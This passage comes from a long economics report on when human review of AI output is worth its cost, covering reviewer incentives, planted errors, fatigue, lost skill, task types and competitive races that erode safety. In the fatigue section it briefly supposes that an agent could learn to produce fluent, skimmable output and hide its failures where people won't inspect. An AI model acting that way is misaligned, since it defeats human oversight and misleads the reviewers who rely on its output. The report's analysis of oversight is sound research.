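Planted errors also help a firm estimate d, the reviewer's detection rate. With an error rate of 0.1%, 10,000 payments contain only about ten real errors to learn from. If the firm plants 200 more, it can estimate d to within about six percentage points, as long as the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

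The evidence that planting errors makes people more careful is thin. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey data and protein data, combining it with a method for choosing which items people should label. For the same statistical precision, the combination cost about 80% less on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But they calculated the labelers' effort from their model rather than observing it, so these are the savings a firm could expect if people responded as the model predicts. The experiments with mammograms, teaching videos and physicians in Pakistan didn't compare reviewers who expected planted errors with reviewers who didn't.

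Mitchell and colleagues propose using planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for performance evaluations. This warning conflicts with Yin and colleagues' scheme, in which the results determine pay.

### When workers decide whether to check

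The reviewer is often the person who chose to use the AI. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, for example, the worker could do the task by hand instead. The worker and the institution weigh errors differently. In the paper's main example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The institution also bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%.

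Suppose a worker is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking isn't worth the effort, and doing a task by hand takes 1.3 units of effort. The expected value to the worker is 3.2 by hand and 3.1 with the AI, so the worker does the task by hand, which is worth 7.11 to the institution. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 66%, the expected value to the worker of using it rises to 3.24, so the worker hands it every task. The value to the institution then falls to 5.16, more than a quarter less than before the AI improved.

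A small difference in skill can have the same effect. With the AI at 65%, a slightly slower worker, who needs 1.5 units of effort per task, would also leave every task entirely to the AI. A worker who is good at finding errors may switch just as suddenly from working by hand to using the AI and checking its output thoroughly, which can benefit the institution.

Workers who already use the AI cut back on checking more gradually as it improves, but they still stop too early for the institution. In the paper's example, if the slower worker becomes moderately good at finding errors, they stop checking once the AI's error rate falls below about 14%, whereas the institution would want some checking until it fell below about 2%. Between those rates, skipping the checks is sensible for the worker but loses the institution money.

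The sudden switch from manual work to AI depends on assuming that each additional task handed over is worth the same to the worker. When the paper adds a cost that rises with the share of work handed over, some workers use the AI for only part of their work and the switch is more gradual. Workers who overestimate the AI hand over more than they should, even by their own standards. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats workers' misperception of AI as a reason a better system may not improve the combined result.

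*Delegation and Verification Under AI* illustrates how to fit the model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched them in 15. The AI alone matched them in 14. The clinician's two-case drop could easily be chance, though it looks like a trade of accuracy for time, and the paper doesn't present the exercise as a test of the model.

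Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) in which a firm may want a person in charge even if the AI would make better decisions, because having authority motivates people to pay attention. Improving the AI can then hurt the firm. For example, suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and the person in charge corrects half of its errors, so 95% of decisions are right. If the AI improves to 94% and the person stops paying attention, only 94% are right.

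There is experimental evidence for this drop in effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* developed a similar model and tested it in a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 resumes to judge applicants' math ability. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, according to which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with lower-quality AI or none. This supports the claim that a better AI can make people less careful, but it doesn't show how much it would cost a firm to make them careful again.

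*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for people working with AI. Bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved the combined performance of people and AI, which suggests that some overreliance comes from poor incentives. But they made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks. Some people also relied on the AI less even when it was clearly better than they were, so a bonus for independent judgment may lead people to reject correct output as well as catch errors.

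A drop in effort is not always a problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and that the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. Cachon and Bastani similarly favor AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the invoice firm's average error rate is 1% but all the errors are in a tenth of the payments, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. If the reviewer also knows which tenth it is, the bonus formula gives a necessary bonus of $29 instead of $286, and the firm has to offer it only on those payments. Care then costs an average of less than $3 across all payments.

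### Fatigue and lost skill

Better pay may not be enough if reviewers are too tired to concentrate or no longer know the work well. In the bonus formula, either problem lowers d. If a reviewer puts in the same effort but catches only 35% of errors instead of 70%, the firm has to double the bonus.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes fatigue likely. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each step the agent takes, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" for the inattention Anthropic noticed in users with dozens of requests to approve. When nearly every request is routine, approving becomes automatic, and people don't easily switch to careful thinking when a request needs it. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, experienced developers took shortcuts such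 as trusting an agent to follow its plan, or assuming code was correct because it had passed its tests.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce more output of that kind. An agent that could predict what people won't inspect might hide its failures there. The paper doesn't test either possibility.

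Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan that is already under way. That is a good reason to think this will be harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people will fail to learn it. Some of the proposed remedies, such as having reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, don't depend on whether people learn it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

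The evidence on lost skill is stronger. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists, who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After they began using AI routinely, their detection rate when they worked without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the invoice firm's reviewer lost the same proportion of their ability, d would fall from 70% to about 55%, and the bonus at an error rate of 1% would rise from $286 to about $362. But the study compared detection rates before and after, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop.

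Singh and colleagues also cite studies of people who were still learning. Programmers who used AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code on their own, and gained little speed. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but later scored below classmates who had never used it. These findings suggest a firm could run short of good reviewers because beginners never acquire the skill, even if its experts keep theirs. None of these three groups had reviewing AI output as their main job, so the size of the effect on reviewers is uncertain.

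Singh and colleagues' own model treats skill as a reserve for when the AI fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses one of its results to calculate the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

h = γ/(φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. At this share, the learning that comes from AI failures, hφπ, balances the forgetting, (1 − h)γ. If φ is ten times γ, people must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, 91% when it fails 1% of the time, and 99% when it fails 0.1% of the time. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* estimates that people would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI.

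A firm that followed this advice would hardly use its AI. The numbers are so high because, in this formula, people learn only when the AI fails. If reviewers can also learn from past mistakes or planted errors, they need to do much less of the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for the same purpose but don't estimate how much would be enough.

Practice reduces the firm's output now, and the reviewer can take the resulting skill to another employer. In Singh and colleagues' model, firms therefore invest less in skill when workers give little thought to what a job will teach them. When workers care a lot about this, a firm may invest more, because jobs that build skill attract better applicants. But the firm then gives the most practice to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. The least skilled workers may get the least practice, although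 they would get the most if workers couldn't change jobs.

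## Which kinds of work gain from review, and which do not?

Review can be worthwhile for one kind of work and waste money on another, even if the same AI system does both. Four properties of a task explain much of the difference: how much checking costs compared with doing the work, how large the loss from an error is and whether it can be undone, how soon an error becomes noticeable, and whether the AI system flags uncertain output.

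Checking takes little work when a right answer is easy to recognize. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives the example of mathematical proofs, which software can check automatically. At the other extreme, judging the results of open-ended research takes a lot of expert labor.

This property also determines whether AI saves time when a person checks everything. If the reviewer redoes every rejected draft from scratch, AI saves time only when the share of drafts accepted exceeds the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. That ratio was 27% in the tests by Patwardhan and colleagues. Experts preferred only 12.5% of GPT-4o's drafts, so using it lost time. They preferred 29% of those from o4-mini, a later model, and using it was about 2% faster than working by hand.

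The loss from an error depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email or flagging a database entry with sending the email or deleting the database. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, lists five criteria for how far to automate an action and ranks reversibility highest, because it "converts an error into a cost". Another criterion is time, since nobody can approve each action when decisions have to be made faster than a competent person can review them, even if approval would be valuable.

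For a reversible error, the loss is roughly

L = u + ht,

where u is the cost of undoing it, h is the harm it does per hour, and t is the number of hours before someone notices. Suppose a wrong price in an online shop costs $20 to correct and loses $30 an hour. If the shop notices after one hour, L is $50, and an $8 check that catches 70% of errors breaks even at an error rate of 23%. If it takes two days, L is $1,460 and the break-even rate is 0.8%.

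Errors that come to light late are therefore more worth catching, but they may also be harder to catch, because a reviewer who never learns how earlier cases turned out has little chance to improve. So a long delay can raise L and lower d.

### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy from two costs. They arrange tasks on a scale from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating task i is

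a(i) = i/K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The cost of checking the result is

c(i) = wt(i)/S,

where w is the wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t(i) is the time before the true outcome becomes clear. That time ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports to years for a venture capital investment.

A task is cheap to automate if a(i) is less than the wage, and affordable to check if c(i) is less than a checking budget, b. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

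| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it adequately |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can check | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that others cannot affordably check |

Catalini and colleagues use the model to argue that chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge the results in seconds. They expect problems in work such as corporate strategy, where an AI system can produce something convincing long before anyone finds out whether it was right.

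The formula for c(i) counts a long wait for the outcome as a cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that a reviewer who approves something remains responsible for it until the outcome is clear. But a lawyer needs the same amount of time to read a contract whether a flaw in it would surface next week or in five years. If the delay mainly increases the loss from a flaw, work with slow feedback may be the most worth checking, even though the model always assigns it the highest checking cost.

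In the formula, experience makes checking cheaper, but experienced reviewers also earn more. If wages rise proportionally faster than experience, a more experienced reviewer costs more per check. For example, if wages are proportional to S^1.5, doubling a reviewer's experience, S, raises the cost of a check by 41%.

### Will firms deploy work that they can't afford to check?

Catalini and colleagues claim that firms will. Part of their argument follows from the two cost formulas. The share of tasks that are cheap to automate equals wK until it reaches 100%, so if a quarter of tasks qualify now, all of them would qualify if K quadrupled. The share that people can afford to check doesn't depend on K. As K grows, more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

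The model also implies that automation can make checking more expensive. If people gain experience by doing routine work, and AI takes over half of their practice, S eventually falls by half and the cost of every check doubles, unless people practice in some other way.

These deductions are sound, but they assume that growing K makes AI cheaper without making checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers, whose cost would fall as K grows, but argue that they would share the blind spots of the systems they check, so output would look verified without being reliable.

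The deployment claim is an assumption. In the core model, a firm automates a task whenever a(i) is less than w, and the error rate and the loss do not affect that decision. The model also takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of K as given.

Suppose the invoice firm can prepare a payment by hand for $20 without errors, or have the AI do it for 10 cents with a 1% error rate. Errors cost $500, as before, so an $8 review would save at most $5 per payment on average and isn't worth doing. Without review, the AI's payments cost an average of $5.10 each, including losses from errors. That is much less than $20, so the firm deploys the AI unchecked, as the model predicts.

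Now suppose the firm also makes some complicated payments, where an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $40. Review would save $35, so it still doesn't pay. But an unreviewed payment now costs $50.10 on average, and the firm does better by preparing these payments by hand. The model would have it use the AI anyway. For a firm that counts its losses, deploying unchecked output makes sense only if

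pdL < c and a + pL < w.

The first condition makes review unprofitable, and the second means the AI costs less than a person even when its errors are counted. Both are easiest to meet when the firm pays for little of the harm those errors cause.

Catalini and colleagues come close to this later in the paper, when they let the firm choose its checking budget. The firm picks the budget that minimizes the sum of its verification spending and its expected liability from unverified failures. With a perfect reviewer, this amounts to checking a task when pL > c. The best budget rises with the firm's liability and falls to the minimum if the firm has none. They derive this result but only sketch the extension. They also find that firms with more AI agents choose larger budgets, but this depends on assuming that the cost of verification does not grow with the amount of work to verify.

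If the checking budget is pdL, it also shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, so work can enter the Runaway Risk Zone because it rarely goes wrong. The zone therefore includes safe work that doesn't need checking as well as dangerous work that is too expensive to check. Telling them apart requires measuring p and L.

### Six kinds of document work

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how often AI makes mistakes in the kind of document work that regulated financial firms do every day. Ahuja tested four AI models on six workflows in three configurations: a plain one, one that had to cite sources and state its confidence, and one that also checked its own output. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations three times.

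| Workflow | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying twelve fields from a fund document | 100% |
| Screening names against a list | 98.3% |
| Summarizing a long filing with sources | 96.4% |
| Classifying clients under EU financial rules | 88.9% |
| Comparing fees and other terms across four filings | 88.1% |
| Reconciling a balance with a list of transactions | 79.9% |

Ahuja attributes the differences to whether a task requires arithmetic or applying a rule. But the low score for reconciliation comes mostly from one model, which scored 31.9%, while the other three scored between 91.7% and 98.6%. The summary score is also a more lenient measure than it seems, because it measures only whether the cited passages appear in the filing.

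The weak model could have passed a demonstration. It correctly judged whether a balance reconciled about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve, but it was much worse at finding the size of the discrepancy. Of the 72 combinations, 57 got at least one case entirely right in a single run. Only 32 met Ahuja's stricter standard for production, which also requires sustained accuracy, consistent answers, genuine citations and useful confidence scores.

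Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. The reviewer would start with the answers in which the AI had stated the least confidence. Ahuja set the cutoff using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. All of the plain configuration's output needed review, because it gave no indication of which answers to check. When the AI cited sources and stated its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed below 1% in 17 of 20 combinations.

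Having the AI check its own work reduced the share of output inspected to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 combinations, and the AI took 2.3 times as long as in the plain configuration. Part of the apparent saving may have come from too little review, since Ahuja calculates that, even with hindsight, keeping errors within the limit would have required inspecting 47% of this output.

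The fall from 100% to 49% probably overstates what the confidence scores contribute. Ahuja's procedure assigns full review to any system that gives no confidence scores, but a firm that can't tell risky outputs from safe ones should review all of them or none, depending on the error rate. The plain configuration made no mistakes when copying fields, so a firm could have met the 1% limit there without review. With hindsight, it needed review of only 37.5% of its output on average.

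The confidence scores were also weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, this ability averaged 0.63 when the AI cited sources and stated its confidence. For summaries, it was only 0.52 across all configurations.

The study has one author and a modest sample. A script generated the documents for four of the six workflows, and these are cleaner than real ones. The production standards reflect one practitioner's judgment. No human reviewers took part, so the results assume that a person who inspects an error always corrects it. With citations and confidence scores, 5.2% of the AI's answers were wrong on average. A reviewer who caught 70% of those errors would still leave 1.6% of answers wrong after inspecting all of them, which is above Ahuja's limit.

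The study's answer key wrongly classified a client, so two models lost marks for correct answers. All of Ahuja's automated checks missed the mistake, and Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result. For reconciliation, however, a script could confirm the answers by adding up the transactions again. Where such a check is possible, a firm may not need a human reviewer.

### Errors in food benefits

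Errors are common and expensive in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. According to Southeast AgNET's *SNAP Error Rate Percentages Higher than Expected* (2026), states' overpayments and underpayments officially totaled 10.62% of benefit dollars, or $10.1 billion, in fiscal year 2025.

The simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares AI flags with other ways of choosing what to check before a state pays. Human caseworkers make the original decisions, so the simulation tests whether flagging where to look makes review cheaper, not whether people can catch an AI's errors.

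One alternative is a statistical risk score, which identifies cases likely to contain an error but doesn't locate it. The simulation assumes that a reviewer then needs ten minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Checking an AI flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags point to real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those errors.

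At the assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, checking a flag costs $3.33, and 64% of flags lead to a correction, so each correction costs about $5.20. A ten-minute search costs $6.67. If one case in ten has an error in the part being searched, each corrected case costs about $133.

The simulation covers 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more. Risk scores alone bring 25 of them below 6%, AI flags alone 19, and the two together 26. In jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination succeed, review labor typically costs about seven times as much with risk scores alone. The combination stayed cheaper in most of these jurisdictions when the paper's assumptions were varied one at a time.

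But the cost advantage comes mostly from assuming that flags are accurate and quick to check, and the paper describes AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven. The five-minute figure has some support from one state, where experienced caseworkers checked earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case.

AI flags also catch only errors that leave a trace. An AI system can compare a pay stub with the income a caseworker entered, but it can't find a job the applicant never mentioned. In California, flags alone quickly bring the simulated error rate below 6%. In Massachusetts, the AI runs out of errors it can detect, so reviewers also have to search unflagged cases.

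SNAP also shows how a rule can change L without changing the errors. The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits, so states had less reason to prevent overpayments. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs.

The value of one check therefore depends on how many others the state carries out. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits, has an error rate of 7%, and faces the minimum charge of $50 million. If it corrected $9 million of errors, its rate would still be 6.1% and it would owe the full charge. Correcting slightly more than $10 million would bring the rate below 6% and eliminate the charge. The state can't decide about each case separately, as the invoice firm can, because its total loss is not the sum of losses from individual cases.

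### Software

Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 196,212 pull requests at a company whose managers had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before.

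The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and follow-up fixes showed no clear increase. The company would probably have had to undo more changes if the missing human reviews had been catching many serious errors that nothing else caught.

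This suggests that the company lost little, at least in the short run, by dropping some human review. But AI reviewers filled part of the gap, so it doesn't show that the code would have been as good without any review. He et al. warn that their measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Review also helps programmers learn how their colleagues' code works, a benefit that the rule pdL > c leaves out.

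People may also still review the work, but less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Reviewers could be writing fewer comments because they are paying less attention or because the code is better.

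Checking AI-written code doesn't seem to have become faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same programmers. That figure includes waiting time, so the time reviewers spent working may have changed by a different amount.

Meta is trying to make checking less work by directing people to the riskiest code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks the parts of a change that most need human attention and estimates how far the AI has departed from the programmer's request. Programmers can then review their own AI-written changes. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to such a change since launch. That is encouraging, but some defects surface late and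 others are hard to trace.

Human review is less valuable for software because automated tests are cheap, many errors show up quickly, and programmers can usually undo a change. Review is more valuable for a change that deletes customers' data, because restoring the old code doesn't restore the data.

### Comparing the tasks

For long professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues provide both an error rate and a checking cost. They asked experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic". Since at most 61% of drafts lost, at most about 18% of all drafts were unfit for use, and at most about 2% were catastrophic.

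Checking a draft cost $86 on average. If the expert catches 70% of unfit drafts, review pays for itself when using an unfit draft would cost the firm more than about $700, not counting the cost of redoing the work. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which raises this threshold. If 5% of drafts were unfit, it would be about $2,500.

In the table below, M marks a measured figure and E an estimate. The estimates for software, customer service, legal filings and medical imaging are illustrative assumptions, so those rows show how a task's properties affect the answer, not what a typical firm would find. The expected saving is pdL, with reviewers assumed to catch 70% of errors in all but two rows. The SNAP row uses the simulation's 80%, and the mammogram row uses the 46% that the most experienced radiologists achieved in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

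False rejections, in which a radiologist wrongly changes a correct AI reading, could reverse the result for mammograms. If a false rejection is as harmful as a missed error, review is worthwhile only when radiologists wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 correct readings. The radiologists in that experiment appeared to change far more.

| Task | Error rate (p) | Checking cost (c) | Loss (L) | Expected saving | Which case holds |
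|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a field from a fund document | 0% (M) | $1 (E) | $500 (E) | $0 | Pure cost, if the error rate is really zero |
| Reconciling a balance, without the weakest model | 1.4% to 8.3% (M) | $10 (E) | $500 (E) | $5 to $29 | Depends on the model |
| Long professional task, GPT-5 | Up to 18% (M) | $86 (M) | $1,000 (E) | Up to $124 | Input if the rate is above about 12% |
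| Flagged item in a SNAP case | 80% (E) | $3.33 (E) | At least $56, the smallest error that counts (M) | At least $36 | Input, if the state bears the loss |
| Software change that is easy to undo | 5% (E) | $25 (E) | $200 (E) | $7 | Review loses money |
| Software change that can delete data | 1% (E) | $25 (E) | $50,000 (E) | $350 | Input |
| Routine answer to a customer | 5% (E) | $0.50 (E) | $5 (E) | $0.18 | Review loses money |
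| Citation in a legal filing | 1% (E) | $10 (E) | $5,000 (E) | $35 | Input |
| Mammogram reading | 1% (E) | $1.60 (E) | $50,000 (E) | $230 before false rejections | Depends on false rejections |

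## Will competition keep review or remove it?

Suppose several firms prepare payments for other businesses, and each firm pays for its own errors. With the invoice firm's costs and an 8% error rate, the effort formula gives a best review time of 8.3 minutes. At that length, review and escaped errors together cost $23.86 per payment. The total is $34.76 with 20-minute reviews and $40 with no review.

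If these firms compete on price, fees will fall toward the lowest cost. A firm with 20-minute reviews will have to shorten them or lose money. A firm with no review is in a worse position, because its costs are $16 per payment above the lowest. Competition therefore shortens reviews to 8.3 minutes, the length that is best for the firm, but no further.

At an error rate of 2%, the best review time is zero, so a firm that reviews at all has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. In that case, competition can remove review completely.

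The floor also depends on how customers respond to speed. In the earlier example with a 4% error rate, an $8 review saves $14, so the firm gains $6 per payment. Now suppose review slows a firm down, and that if only one of two rivals reviews, it loses sales worth $10 per payment to its faster rival.

| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | +$6 | −$4 |
| **Firm doesn't review** | +$10 | $0 |

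Each firm earns $4 more by not reviewing, whether or not its rival reviews. Both therefore stop, and each ends up $6 worse off than if both had continued. If the faster firm took sales worth less than $6, both would keep reviewing. A firm that is free to choose considers its whole profit, including the sales it wins or loses, so it may stop reviewing even when review saves money on errors, if greater speed attracts enough customers.

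### Races to build AI

The best-known models of this problem are about building AI, not deploying it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of zero.

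Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let n be the number of teams and M the range over which their capabilities vary. Let E be their enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, x, raises its chance of winning by x/M, and winning instead of losing is worth S × E, where S is the safety level. But the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by x. The gain and the loss balance when

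S = M/(nE).

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can skimp on safety to move faster. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each chooses a safety level equal to M divided by the product of E and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 100%. M is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, and E is how much a team dislikes a rival winning, with 1 meaning it is as bad as a disaster. When M and E are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If E is only 0.5, two teams choose full safety. With M and E at 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 50% when they don't know any team's capabilities.

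In this model, even the first unit of safety slows a team, but safety also protects the prize, so it isn't only a cost. A team with no rivals would choose full safety. Competing teams give up safety they value because only the fastest one wins, which is the same trap as in the table above.

Making the prize less one-sided therefore helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by every team to donate part of its winnings. Suppose there are two teams, M and E are both 1, and each team pledges half its winnings to causes it values 60% as much as keeping the money. Losing is then less bad, and the safety level rises from 50% to 80%.

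Han and colleagues also model development, but as a race over many rounds in which teams copy whichever strategy earns the most. In their main example, teams that ignore safety move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that loses them everything. If all teams ignore safety, they earn 1.5 times as quickly, so a setback risk above 33% leaves them worse off on average than if they were all safe. But unsafe behavior keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. Between 33% and 78%, competition therefore removes safety even though all the teams would do better with it.

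These thresholds apply when the final prize is much larger than what teams earn along the way. In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more, and safe strategies usually win if unsafe teams face enough risk of a setback or of being caught.

More recent work often makes the same assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety as a computational and time burden that slows development, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence that developers are minimizing that burden. Laboratories could have closed those teams for other reasons, so the closures are weak evidence of how large the burden is.

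Jensen and colleagues let the burden vary. The parameter θ in their model sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. In their main illustration, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Doubling both budgets then multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by

2^(0.5 − 0.5θ).

The odds improve by 41% if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by 29% if θ is 2. When computing power gets cheaper and identical competitors buy more of it, they become safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. Jensen and colleagues found this pattern by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but they have not proved that it always holds. They think a large tradeoff is more likely for advanced AI, but they don't estimate θ.

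Developers in a race may cut safety because they want to win or because others will bear most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate these motives. In its main scenario, three competing laboratories pass through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The contest for the prize explains 65% of this difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the motives can be removed. The contest's share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. These shares depend heavily on the setup, since the strength of the contest was set to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

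One laboratory that slows down on its own achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

### An experiment with racing players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They paired participants online, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also brought higher immediate earnings. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

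The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 choices from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always chose Unsafe and won would lose everything nine times out of ten. The planned comparison between the 60% and 90% groups found no difference, and players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

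Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. But in the same estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

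Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It was also set up so that Unsafe was faster and paid more. It therefore supports the claim that people match a rival's shortcuts when shortcuts are rewarded, but it doesn't test whether skipping human review is rewarded.

### What carries over to firms that use AI

A firm that uses AI to pay invoices earns money on every payment, unlike a laboratory racing to build the first powerful system, so its market looks more like the long race in Han and colleagues' model than the short one. A slower firm loses some customers but not the whole market. An error usually costs hundreds of dollars, not everything the firm has, so the firm can learn from its mistakes.

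The trap in the race models can still arise where being first wins the sale. A lender that takes a day to review a loan offer may lose the borrower to one that answers in a minute. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a new model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that delay risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Competition can increase safety when firms pay for their own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which firms deploy the same AI model and compete for customers. Accidents cost each firm money through penalties or damage to its reputation, and a firm can prevent some of them by paying for extra safety training. Lower accident costs let a firm sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. Those captured sales raise the firm's own profit but add nothing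 to the industry's total, so firms invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their joint profit.

Tsoy's formulas imply that five firms each invest about 50% more than would maximize joint profit if their products are halfway between unrelated and identical and doubling the training data halves accident costs. With two firms, the excess is about 15%.

More competition doesn't always increase safety in this model. Each firm in the five-firm market invests about 17% less than each firm in the two-firm market, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. But a firm pays for human review output by output, so apart from the setup cost, a small firm has as much reason as a large one to review each payment.

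In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety changes nothing if it is below the level that firms choose for themselves. A higher minimum increases safety but reduces profits and may lead firms to stop using the AI. The model's result that competition helps comes from a setting where firms pay for accidents, safety training costs money but never makes the AI less useful, and catastrophic risks are left out.

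### Harm that the firm doesn't pay for

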